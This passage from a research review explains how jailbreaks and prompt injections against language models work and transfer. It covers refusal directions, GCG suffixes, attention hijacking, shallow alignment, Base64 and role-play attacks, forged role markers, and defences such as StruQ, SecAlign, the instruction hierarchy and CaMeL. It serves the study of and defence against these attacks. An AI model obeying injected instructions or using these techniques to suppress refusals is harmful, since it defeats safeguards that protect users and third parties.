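Soft prompts did transfer among 13 closely related models: the original Llama 3 3B and 12 versions saved while fine-tuning it on three datasets. The researchers compared coordinates by calculating the cosine similarity of the vectors that two models gave for the same text. The similarity was above 0.9 for pairs of these models and below 0.05 for independent models. Fine-tuning changes the coordinates little, which may also be part of the reason the attacks of Tan and colleagues still worked after it.

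Every model receives the same pixels, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the language model inside it receives the connector's vectors instead. They argue that, for the language model, an image is therefore more like a direct change to its internal activity than like shared input. In support of this, they found that no two of the models they compared had similar vectors for the same pictures after the connector. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks did transfer.

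Their text suffixes for the same kind of vision-language models tended to transfer better when source and target shared a language model, while a shared vision encoder made little difference. By contrast, a shared language model had not helped the image attacks of Schaeffer and colleagues.

It is less clear whether image attacks will keep failing to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they did not claim transfer was impossible. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report image attacks that transfer strongly between models and between requests. They attribute the earlier failures to overfitting to a single source model. If their result holds up, private coordinates make image transfer difficult but not impossible, and developers shouldn't rely on them as a defence.

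### Are models becoming more alike?

If similarity helps attacks transfer, transfer could become easier as models develop. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models become more alike as they become more capable, even when their design and training data differ. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it as the claim that models converge towards one shared statistical representation of the world. Angell and colleagues see their results as consistent with the hypothesis, because a jailbreak that exploits a common representation would work on many models. Gupta and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that attacks on internal coordinates might one day transfer widely too.

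Later work supports only part of the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many similarity scores rise just because networks get wider or deeper. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores computed after shuffling the data, which destroys any real correspondence between the models. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Models still placed the same inputs near each other, but not at similar distances.

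This is fairly encouraging for the score that Angell and colleagues used, which is of the type that survived the correction, but less so for the idea that internal attacks will soon transfer everywhere. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the neighbour score ignores distances. It also ignores rotation, so the two networks in the proof by Gupta and colleagues would have a perfect neighbour score of 1, even though an internal attack on one would usually fail on the other. To transfer, internal attacks need the models' coordinates to line up, which has so far been shown mainly for models with a common starting point.

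Even for text attacks, two models that represent the same prompts as neighbours may respond differently. Both could place a disguised request for a weapon next to ordinary chemistry homework, yet one might answer it while the other refuses. The outcome depends on how each model uses its representation of the request to determine whether to refuse.

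## What attacks change inside a model

Several groups have studied refusal by reading and altering the numbers an open-weight model computes on the way to an answer. Refusal depends largely on a small part of this internal activity, and the machine-generated suffixes that work on many requests strongly suppress that part. This explains fairly well how one suffix can work on many requests to a single model, but much less well why it transfers to some models and not to others.

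### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of a model's internal vectors that controls refusal. They gave 13 open-weight chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and recorded the vectors at the template tokens, the fixed markers that a chat system inserts between the user's request and the answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

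$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each combination of layer and template token gives one candidate. The researchers tested the candidates on another 32 requests of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

To test what the direction does, they removed it or added it. Let $x$ be the vector for a token and $\hat{r}$ the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The two changes are

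$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} \qquad\qquad x' = x + r$$

The formula on the left deletes the part of $x$ that lies along the refusal direction. Applying it at every layer and token made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests much more likely to answer them. The formula on the right, applied at one layer, made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories.

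Removing the direction didn't work equally well on every model. On 159 requests from HarmBench, the success rate was 79.2% on Qwen 7B but only 22.6% on Llama 2 7B and 4.4% on Llama 2 70B. The two Llama models ran with their default system prompt, standing instructions that tell them to be safe. Without it, their rates rose to 79.9% and 62.9%. Apparently something besides this direction can still make a model refuse.

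The name "refusal direction" is also a guess about what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their method can't distinguish these from refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the method on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't, which ties the direction more closely to what the model does.

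### One direction or several

Models refuse for many reasons. They may decline to help with a crime, to give legal advice, or to answer a question that lacks a necessary detail. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions differed a good deal. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

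Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect: the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. At the strength reported for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of each kind of request whichever direction was added. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but the researchers describe the same trade-off at lower strengths.

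The directions had different effects when removed. On a pool of harmful requests that Gemma had refused, removing the direction for a single kind of refusal unlocked at most 14.1% of the requests, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds unlocked 81.1%. In Qwen 7B, the single directions unlocked from 0.9% to 73.5%, and the mixed one unlocked 87.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a common core and add features of their own. An attack that suppresses the core could work on many requests, while one that suppresses only the features behind refusals to give legal advice, for example, would unlock few other requests.

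The core may itself have several parts. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradients instead of averaging to search for directions that control refusal. It found cones of them, meaning sets of directions that can be mixed in any positive proportions to give another direction that controls refusal. It also found strictly independent directions, where removing one doesn't change the model's activity along the other. Perpendicular directions aren't always independent in this sense, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. Two attacks could therefore get past a model's refusals by suppressing different directions.

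### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. They compared the vectors at the last token of the user's request with those at the last template token in the prompt, using two Llama models and one Qwen model. The informative cases were those where a model wrongly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

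When the model answered a harmful request, its internal representations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the last template token they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. The model had represented these requests as harmful but still failed to refuse them. Leaving out the template tokens also lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests on Llama 3 8B from 96.0% to 58.9%, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

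To test for causation, the researchers gave the models harmless requests and asked whether the requests could cause harm. The models normally answer no. Adding activity along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while adding activity along the refusal direction left it at no. A direction that only made the model say no to everything would not have changed the answer to yes.

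Zhao and colleagues studied optimised suffixes, persuasive rewording and hand-written templates. They report that some jailbreak methods lower the refusal signal but leave most of the harmfulness signal in place. This may resolve a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues point out. They found that a suffix suppresses the refusal direction, while an earlier study found that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be right if the model represents refusal and harmfulness separately.

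The separation between harmfulness and refusal could also help explain why some attacks are universal. In the models Zhao and colleagues studied, harmfulness directions varied more across categories of risk than refusal directions did. An attacker may therefore need a new way to hide the harm in requests on each subject, but can suppress refusal with roughly the same method for all of them.

### Suffix push

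Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix, on the small model Qwen 1.8B. The suffix reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested whether this holds in general in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). For each of four models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried the suffixes on requests other than the ones they were made for.

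They describe each attempt with three measures. Let $v$ be the refusal direction, $a$ the model's vector at the end of the plain request, and $a'$ the vector after adding the suffix.

- Refusal connectivity is $a \cdot v$, which measures how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is $a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$, the amount by which the suffix reduces that activation.
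- Orthogonal shift is the length of whatever part of the change $a' - a$ does not lie along $v$.

Here is an invented example with two dimensions, where $v$ is $(1, 0)$ and the model refuses whenever the first number is above 3:

| | Vector | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | (6, 2) | | | refuses |
| With suffix A | (1, 5) | 5 | 3 | answers |
| With suffix B | (5, 8) | 1 | 6 | refuses |

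The plain request has a refusal connectivity of 6. Suffix B moves the vector slightly further than suffix A does, but mostly in a direction that has no effect on refusal. A second request starts at (9, 2). If suffix A also pushes this request by 5, the first number falls only to 4 and the model still refuses. Whether a suffix works should therefore depend on both its push and where the request starts.

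The results mostly fit this explanation. The table below shows how each measure relates to success when all three are in one statistical model. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when the measure rises by one standard deviation, so the coefficients can be compared across rows.

| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
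| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

A coefficient of 1.06 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9, and one of 3.61 by about 37. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success, a push one standard deviation larger would raise this to about 3% on Llama 3.2 and 27% on Llama 2, with the other measures at their averages. The coefficient for the orthogonal shift doesn't have the same sign in every model.

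Refusal connectivity had no significant effect on three of the four models when Ball and colleagues analysed it alone. It became important on two of those three once they took the push into account. One would expect this if the outcome depends on where the vector ends up, because a request that starts higher also ends higher after the same push.

For each attempt, Ball and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the request under attack was to the one for which GCG had made the suffix. This similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and practically none on Vicuna. The effects were statistically significant, but with 990,000 attempts per model even a tiny effect would be. Similarity between requests is therefore not the main reason suffixes work on new ones, at least within this set of 100 requests.

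Suffix push is a less impressive predictor of attack success than its coefficients suggest. Ball and colleagues measured it on the same combinations of request and suffix whose success they wanted to predict, just before the answer begins. By then the model has largely completed the computation that determines whether it refuses, and low activity along the refusal direction is already known to make refusal unlikely. It is more surprising that GCG, which optimizes only for an agreeable opening, keeps finding suffixes that lower this activity on requests not used in the optimization.

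### Does a stronger push cause more success?

Ball and colleagues also changed GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push. They made 2,000 suffixes for Llama 3.2 at each of several settings and tried each suffix on 20 requests. The success rate rose from 1.38% with ordinary GCG to 2.14% at the best setting, but fell below the ordinary rate at the two strongest settings. A similar change that favoured a larger orthogonal shift raised the success rate from 1.45% to 2.65% (from 29 to 53 of 2,000 attempts).

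In another test, they had Vicuna reword each request in ten ways. Versions with lower refusal connectivity were only slightly easier to attack, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Some versions also put the request in a hypothetical setting, which might help an attack for other reasons.

IRIS, which penalises activity along the refusal direction during the suffix search, produced much larger gains, which are stronger evidence of a causal role. The two experiments used different models and different ways of selecting suffixes, so it isn't clear why the gains differ so much. Together with the removal experiments, these results make it likely that suppressing this direction causes some of the suffixes' success.

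### How a suffix takes over the last tokens

Attention carries information from one token to later ones, and a model divides this work among units called attention heads. Arditi and colleagues traced their suffix's effect to attention. They examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction and found that, with the suffix in place, those heads drew less on the harmful request and more on the suffix.

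In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the same effect with 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B. They found each suffix by searching on a single request, then tested it on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

To trace how a suffix acts, the researchers first took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text that follows. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked attention to the template tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked it elsewhere. With attention to the template tokens blocked, most attacks failed even when the researchers had already written an agreeable opening for the answer, so the suffix must do more than supply those first words. In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention output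 at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. This alone made most of the failed attacks succeed.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes there, they split the attention output $Y$ at the last template token into the contributions $Y_i$ of the earlier tokens. The dominance of a piece of text $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} Y_i\big) \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

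If the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and the rest of the prompt contributes $(1, -1)$, then $Y$ is $(4, 0)$. The suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest of the prompt has 0.25. The dominances of all the tokens always add up to 1.

GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as other texts in the same position, including random words, formatting instructions and a hand-written demand for cooperation. In some layers, almost all of the attention output came from the suffix rather than the harmful request.

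Suffixes with more dominance also worked on more requests. Among 350 suffixes on Gemma 2, the rank correlation between average dominance and universality was 0.55 in layer 20, one of the layers where the link was strongest. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 100 suffixes, it reached 0.62. These correlations are moderate, so much of the difference between suffixes must have other causes. But the link remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts that the model refused, so high dominance isn't merely a by-product of success.

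They then tried to change the attention directly, in both directions. Adding a term to GCG that rewards attention to the suffix raised the share of requests on which an average suffix worked:

| Model | Average universality with GCG | With the attention term | Attack success before weakening attention | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |
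| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |

For the last two columns, the researchers took the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens and cut them to a tenth of their strength. They did not specify which part of the text was the suffix. The change lowered the models' scores by up to 1.0 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by up to 2.2 points on a test of helpfulness. The starting rate is 60% on every model because the researchers chose the attacks to produce that rate.

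This is good causal evidence that these suffixes depend on attention, since strengthening it helps them and weakening it stops most of them. Weakening attention is less certain to work as a defence, because GCG made these suffixes against the ordinary models. An attacker who ran the search on a model with weakened attention links might find suffixes that don't depend on them.

### What changes when the attack moves to another model

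Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only two of their models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, with 9,900 attempts in each direction. When suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the pattern resembled the one within Qwen, with a coefficient of 1.34 for suffix push and −1.26 for refusal connectivity. In the other direction, no measure had a significant effect. But so few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 that the analysis could hardly have detected an effect, so this result is weak evidence about whether push matters there.

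Attacks made on the harder model again worked better on the easier one than attacks made on the easier model did on the harder one. But these figures don't explain why a suffix that suppresses refusal in one model should do so in another with different internal coordinates. To study that, one could measure each suffix's push on both models and check whether a strong push on the source goes with a strong push on the target. Ball and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

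Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, do follow attacks from one model to another, but use a different measure. They have the model complete a sentence about the prompt's intent, then delete one token of the prompt at a time and score each token's importance by how much the completion changes. In one example on Llama 2 7B, a GCG suffix held 63% of the total importance, and the two most telling words of the harmful request held only 7% to 8% each. On Llama 2 13B, where the attack failed, the suffix held 35% and the two words held 12% and 14%.

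The researchers attribute this to overfitting. Swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its share from 63% to 40% even on the source model, so its effect depended on the exact order of the tokens. A readable attack that a second model wrote with PAIR also fell in importance, from 67% to 43%, on the larger model.

These percentages all come from a single request. Lin and colleagues also added up the changes in importance between the two models across all of AdvBench. The totals were about 12,900 for GCG, 9,300 for PAIR and 1,900 for their own method, which replaces harmless words in the request with similar ones. Every token adds to the total, so it depends on length. PAIR's text was much longer than GCG's in their example, yet its total is lower, which supports the idea that GCG's suffixes are more closely fitted to their source. The low total for the researchers' own method is weaker evidence,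 because that method adds no text to the request.

Lin and colleagues' method got past GPT-4's refusals on 97.7% of requests, as measured by searching the responses for refusal phrases. When success also required GPT-4 to judge the answer harmful, the rate was 63.6%. Replacing words may sometimes have changed a request's meaning. The experiment shows that an attack without a suffix can get past refusals on many models, but it doesn't show that the attack works for the reason Lin and colleagues give.

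Overfitting to the source also can't be the whole explanation. In the same study, GCG attacks made on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 1.4% of requests to Llama 2 13B and 92.3% of requests to Vicuna 13B, both measured by the phrase search. The attacks were equally overfitted in both cases, so much of the gap must come from how strongly each target refuses. This agrees with the finding that refusal connectivity had a far larger coefficient on Vicuna than on the other three models.

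### Readable attacks and larger models

Nearly all the detailed measurements are of nonsense suffixes, which GCG can produce in any quantity. People who attack deployed systems mostly write ordinary sentences. The hand-written demand for cooperation that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested dominated the last tokens much less than GCG suffixes did, yet some hand-written attacks do work. Readable attacks may therefore rely less on taking over attention and more on making a request look harmless. For instance, the scholarly rewrites that worked on many models might weaken the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found, which a nonsense suffix can leave largely intact. Measuring both signals on an open-weight model, for the same requests with a suffix and with a rewrite, would test this.

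Indirect prompt injection may need a different explanation, because there is often no refusal to suppress. The takeover of attention could still matter if planted text can draw the model's attention away from its user's instructions, as a suffix draws it away from a harmful request. These studies didn't test that.

The models studied are also small. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they analysed their suffix on one with 1.8 billion. Ball and colleagues studied four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, two of them from 2023. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied models with at most 8 billion. Larger models may have more ways to arrive at a refusal. Newer models that write out their reasoning may determine whether to refuse well after the template tokens, where most of these measurements stop. Only the developers of the leading closed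 models can take these measurements on them.

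## Explanations from training, and what defences show about them

Measurements inside a model show which signals an attack suppresses, but not why training leaves those signals so easy to suppress. Researchers have proposed four explanations, each with its own predictions about universality and transfer. Several defences try to remove one of the supposed causes, so they also test the explanations. If the attacks still work after a defence removes a cause, that cause doesn't fully explain why they work.

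### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave two reasons why safety training fails. One, which they called competing objectives, is that developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, so an attacker can write a request that sets these aims against each other. For example, the attacker can ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. Instruction training favours obeying such a harmless demand, and an answer that begins with a cheerful agreement is very unlikely to continue with a refusal. The conflict is built into the training recipe of Ouyang and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning objective rewards preferred answers but also penalises the model for moving away from its pre-trained state.

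The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that its safety examples never included. Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, is one such form. GPT-4 had learned to read it, but had probably seen few or no refusals of requests written in it.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 requests taken from the developers' own safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. These are some of the success rates:

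| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| The same demand with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that forbid the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Popular role-play template | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination of methods | 94% | 81% |

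The altered versions are useful controls because they keep an attack's length and shape but remove the part that is supposed to work. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening succeeded on seven requests and the neutral greeting on two, a small difference. The rules against refusing succeeded on eight requests and the reversed rules on none.

Both reasons concern the form of a request rather than its subject, so they predict that one attack will work on many subjects. As predicted, the strongest combination succeeded on 93% of 317 new requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. The researchers hadn't seen these requests while designing it, but this isn't a strict transfer test because they had access to both models throughout.

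This explanation predicts that an attack should carry over to models that have the ability it relies on and lack safety training for it. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its answers were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read them. The role-play template failed completely on Claude, which Anthropic seems to have trained against harmful role play. That training also led Claude to refuse a harmless request in the same template. It didn't help against other methods. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on Claude.

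Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models won't solve the problem, because safety measures must cover every new ability. They also argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't recognise a harmful request written in it.

Mismatched generalisation can explain almost any successful attack after the fact, because outsiders don't know what a closed model's safety data contain and can always say that the attack fell outside them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their ideas only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two reasons as a hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks, which combine techniques that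 a model resists one at a time. But a combination might also succeed because each technique adds to the pressure to comply, which would be a case of competing objectives. The scholarly rewrites that broke many of 31 models in 2026 are better evidence of gaps in the safety data, since they mainly changed the style of the requests.

A cleaner test would be to train a model on a known list of attack forms, then predict which other forms will get past it before running any of them.

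### Safety training that stops after the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, located the gap in the answer instead of the request. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to request $x$, and $h_1$ its first token. The probability that the model writes this answer is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

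Training can make a complete harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability that the model begins one. If something makes such a model begin a harmful answer, it continues as if it had no safety training.

Ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals begin with the refusal, rather than switching to one halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

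Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The base model had no safety training, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when they started its answers with the most effective refusal opening they tried. On harmful answers, the chat and base models' token predictions differed most over the first few tokens.

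To test the effect of deeper training, the researchers fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. For half of the harmful requests, the model had to refuse after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. For the rest, it had to refuse from the start.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
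| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

In a test of general helpfulness, the model did only slightly worse than before, with its answers beating those of an older model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

The attacks that supply an opening almost stopped working, because the new examples covered that situation. GCG, which searches for a suffix that produces an agreeable opening, lost less of its success, about half on the HEx-PHI requests and about 70% on the AdvBench requests. So the opening matters a good deal, but a suffix does more than produce it, as Ben-Tov and colleagues' attention experiments also showed. Some of the improvement may also come from the additional ordinary refusals.

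The shallow account explains universality well, because the same few opening words fit an answer to any request. It also explains why the strategy of forcing an opening carries over to many models. It gives no reason to expect a particular suffix that works on one model to work on another, and suffixes often don't.

Qi and colleagues also tested attacks that retrain the model. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, 88.9% of harmful requests succeeded. This fell to 4.6% when they limited how far the predictions for the first five tokens could move during the same fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning can impose this limit on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the parameters can fine-tune without it.

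*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) refined this account. It inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and read the model's internal activity there. That activity separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the answer had gone. The information needed for a later refusal was therefore available during the answer, even though safety training had only a shallow effect on the output.

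*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer. It also better resisted attacks that supply the start of the answer. How far into an answer safety training reaches therefore depends on the training method.

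### Instructions and data in one stream

Neither of these accounts explains much about indirect prompt injection, where the planted instruction is often harmless in itself and there is nothing to refuse. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a flaw in early payphones. The telephone network carried its control signal, a 2,600 Hz tone, on the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller could make free calls by playing that tone into the handset. Engineers fixed this by moving control signals to a separate channel. Programmers later dealt with similar attacks on databases by sending the command and the user's data separately.

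A language model has no such separate channel. It has to infer from wording and formatting which parts of its input carry authority, so text that imitates authority can pass for it. If this explanation is right, an attack should work across tasks, because the same imitation can introduce any instruction. It should also transfer between models that have learned to treat similar cues as signs of authority. The forged system messages and formatting in the public competitions fit both predictions.

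The comparison with payphones is limited because a telephone exchange can ignore the voice channel, while a model has to read the data closely to do its job. A marker between the instructions and the data helps only if the model has learned to treat what follows it differently, so every defence of this kind that relies on the model to distinguish the two depends on training.

The StruQ defence separates the instruction from the data with reserved tokens and removes anything resembling those tokens from the data. It also trains the model on examples in which the data contain an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. On versions of Llama and Mistral, every hand-written attack tested succeeded less than 2% of the time, and the models lost little or no usefulness. On Llama, TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9%, but GCG's fell only from 97% to 58%.

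### Teaching a model whom to obey

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) sets several levels of trust, with the developer's system message above the user's message, and both above text from tools such as a web browser. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that agrees with the higher ones, such as a user's request for an answer in Spanish.

The researchers produced two kinds of training example. For instructions that agree, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting.

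They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained without them. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the kinds of attack covered in training and by up to 34% on kinds left out, including jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message without any training worked much less well. However, the model trained on the examples more often refused harmless requests that look like attacks.

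Wallace and colleagues take the results on new kinds of attack as a sign that the model learned the hierarchy itself. The jailbreak result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the researchers put the jailbreak texts in the system message, which has the highest rank. A model that had learned only to obey higher levels would have had no reason to resist them. The model may instead have learned to distrust manipulative wording wherever it appears, which would also explain why it refused harmless requests with similar wording.

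The hierarchy gives attackers a new way to gain influence, which is to imitate a trusted role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training data now consist largely of conversations with marked roles, in which models nearly always obey the system message. Such data strengthen the hierarchy even when nobody intended them to. But the same training gives an attacker's text more influence if the attacker can forge the marker of a trusted role, or if the software around the model attaches the wrong marker.

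Published recipes for training models to enforce instruction hierarchies are still fairly simple. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels and reports that no earlier recipe went beyond three or four.

### What better training achieved, and at what cost

*SecAlign* (2024) replaced StruQ's training with preference optimisation. For each example the model sees two answers, one to the user's instruction and one to the planted instruction, and learns to prefer the first. The strongest attack tested then succeeded 8% of the time, and Llama 3 8B was no less useful after the training.

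When members of the same team applied the method to a larger model and tested it on agent tasks, they found a serious problem. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, traced it to the training examples, which always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data. The model had learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, so the model ignored it and produced nothing.

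They fixed this by placing about half of the planted instructions at the beginning and using the model's own earlier answers as training examples. The table compares three versions of Llama 3.3 70B. AgentDojo tests agents on everyday jobs such as email and banking, while SEP and AlpacaFarm test models on text tasks with an extra instruction planted in the material.

| | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
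|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo jobs completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Fixed attacks on AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Fixed attacks on SEP | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Fixed attacks on AlpacaFarm | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GCG on AlpacaFarm | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect score against attacks on AgentDojo is weak evidence that it works as a defence, because the model hardly acts and so has little chance to do harm. Evaluations of defences should therefore report how well the model works as well as how often attacks succeed. The rise in completed jobs to 84.5% seems specific to this Llama model, which had often failed to call its tools properly. On three other models, the share of jobs completed fell by one to two percentage points.

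The last two rows of the table give the best evidence about the cause. On the same benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, and a search adapted to the defended model succeeded 47.1%. If the model had learned a general rule to ignore all instructions in the data, the wording of the data shouldn't matter so much. It seems to have learned to ignore only the usual kinds of planted instruction, which is another form of mismatched generalisation. Since GCG needs the model's parameters, this result applies mainly to open-weight models.

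Commercial models also resist attacks much better on agent tasks than on SEP. Chen and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases on AgentDojo and 52.6% on SEP. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 2.3% and 74.6%. The developers may have concentrated on agents, where an injection does the most damage. They may also see no harm in a model answering an extra innocent question. Either way, low rates on agent tasks don't show that a model separates instructions from data in general.

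*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows that many other defences reported to work against jailbreaks and prompt injections also fail against attacks adapted to them.

SecAlign is designed for honest users, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks. Nellessen and Kachman ran their trained attacker against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign and succeeded 39.2% of the time. Their attacker spoke to the agent directly instead of hiding instructions in data, so the result isn't evidence against SecAlign's separation of instructions from data. However, participants in the 2026 competition did use hidden instructions to break SecAlign 70B, among other models.

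### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits what a successful injection can do, without trying to make the model resist it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program setting out the steps and the tools to use. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but has no tools and can't send instructions to the first. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

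Separating the two models protects the plan but not the data that pass through it. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send meeting notes to the address in a colleague's email. An injected line in that email can't add a step that deletes files, but it could make the second model return the attacker's address. The unchanged plan would then send the notes to the attacker. To prevent this, CaMeL attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or blocks the action. If the attacker isn't permitted to read the notes, the policy can block the email.

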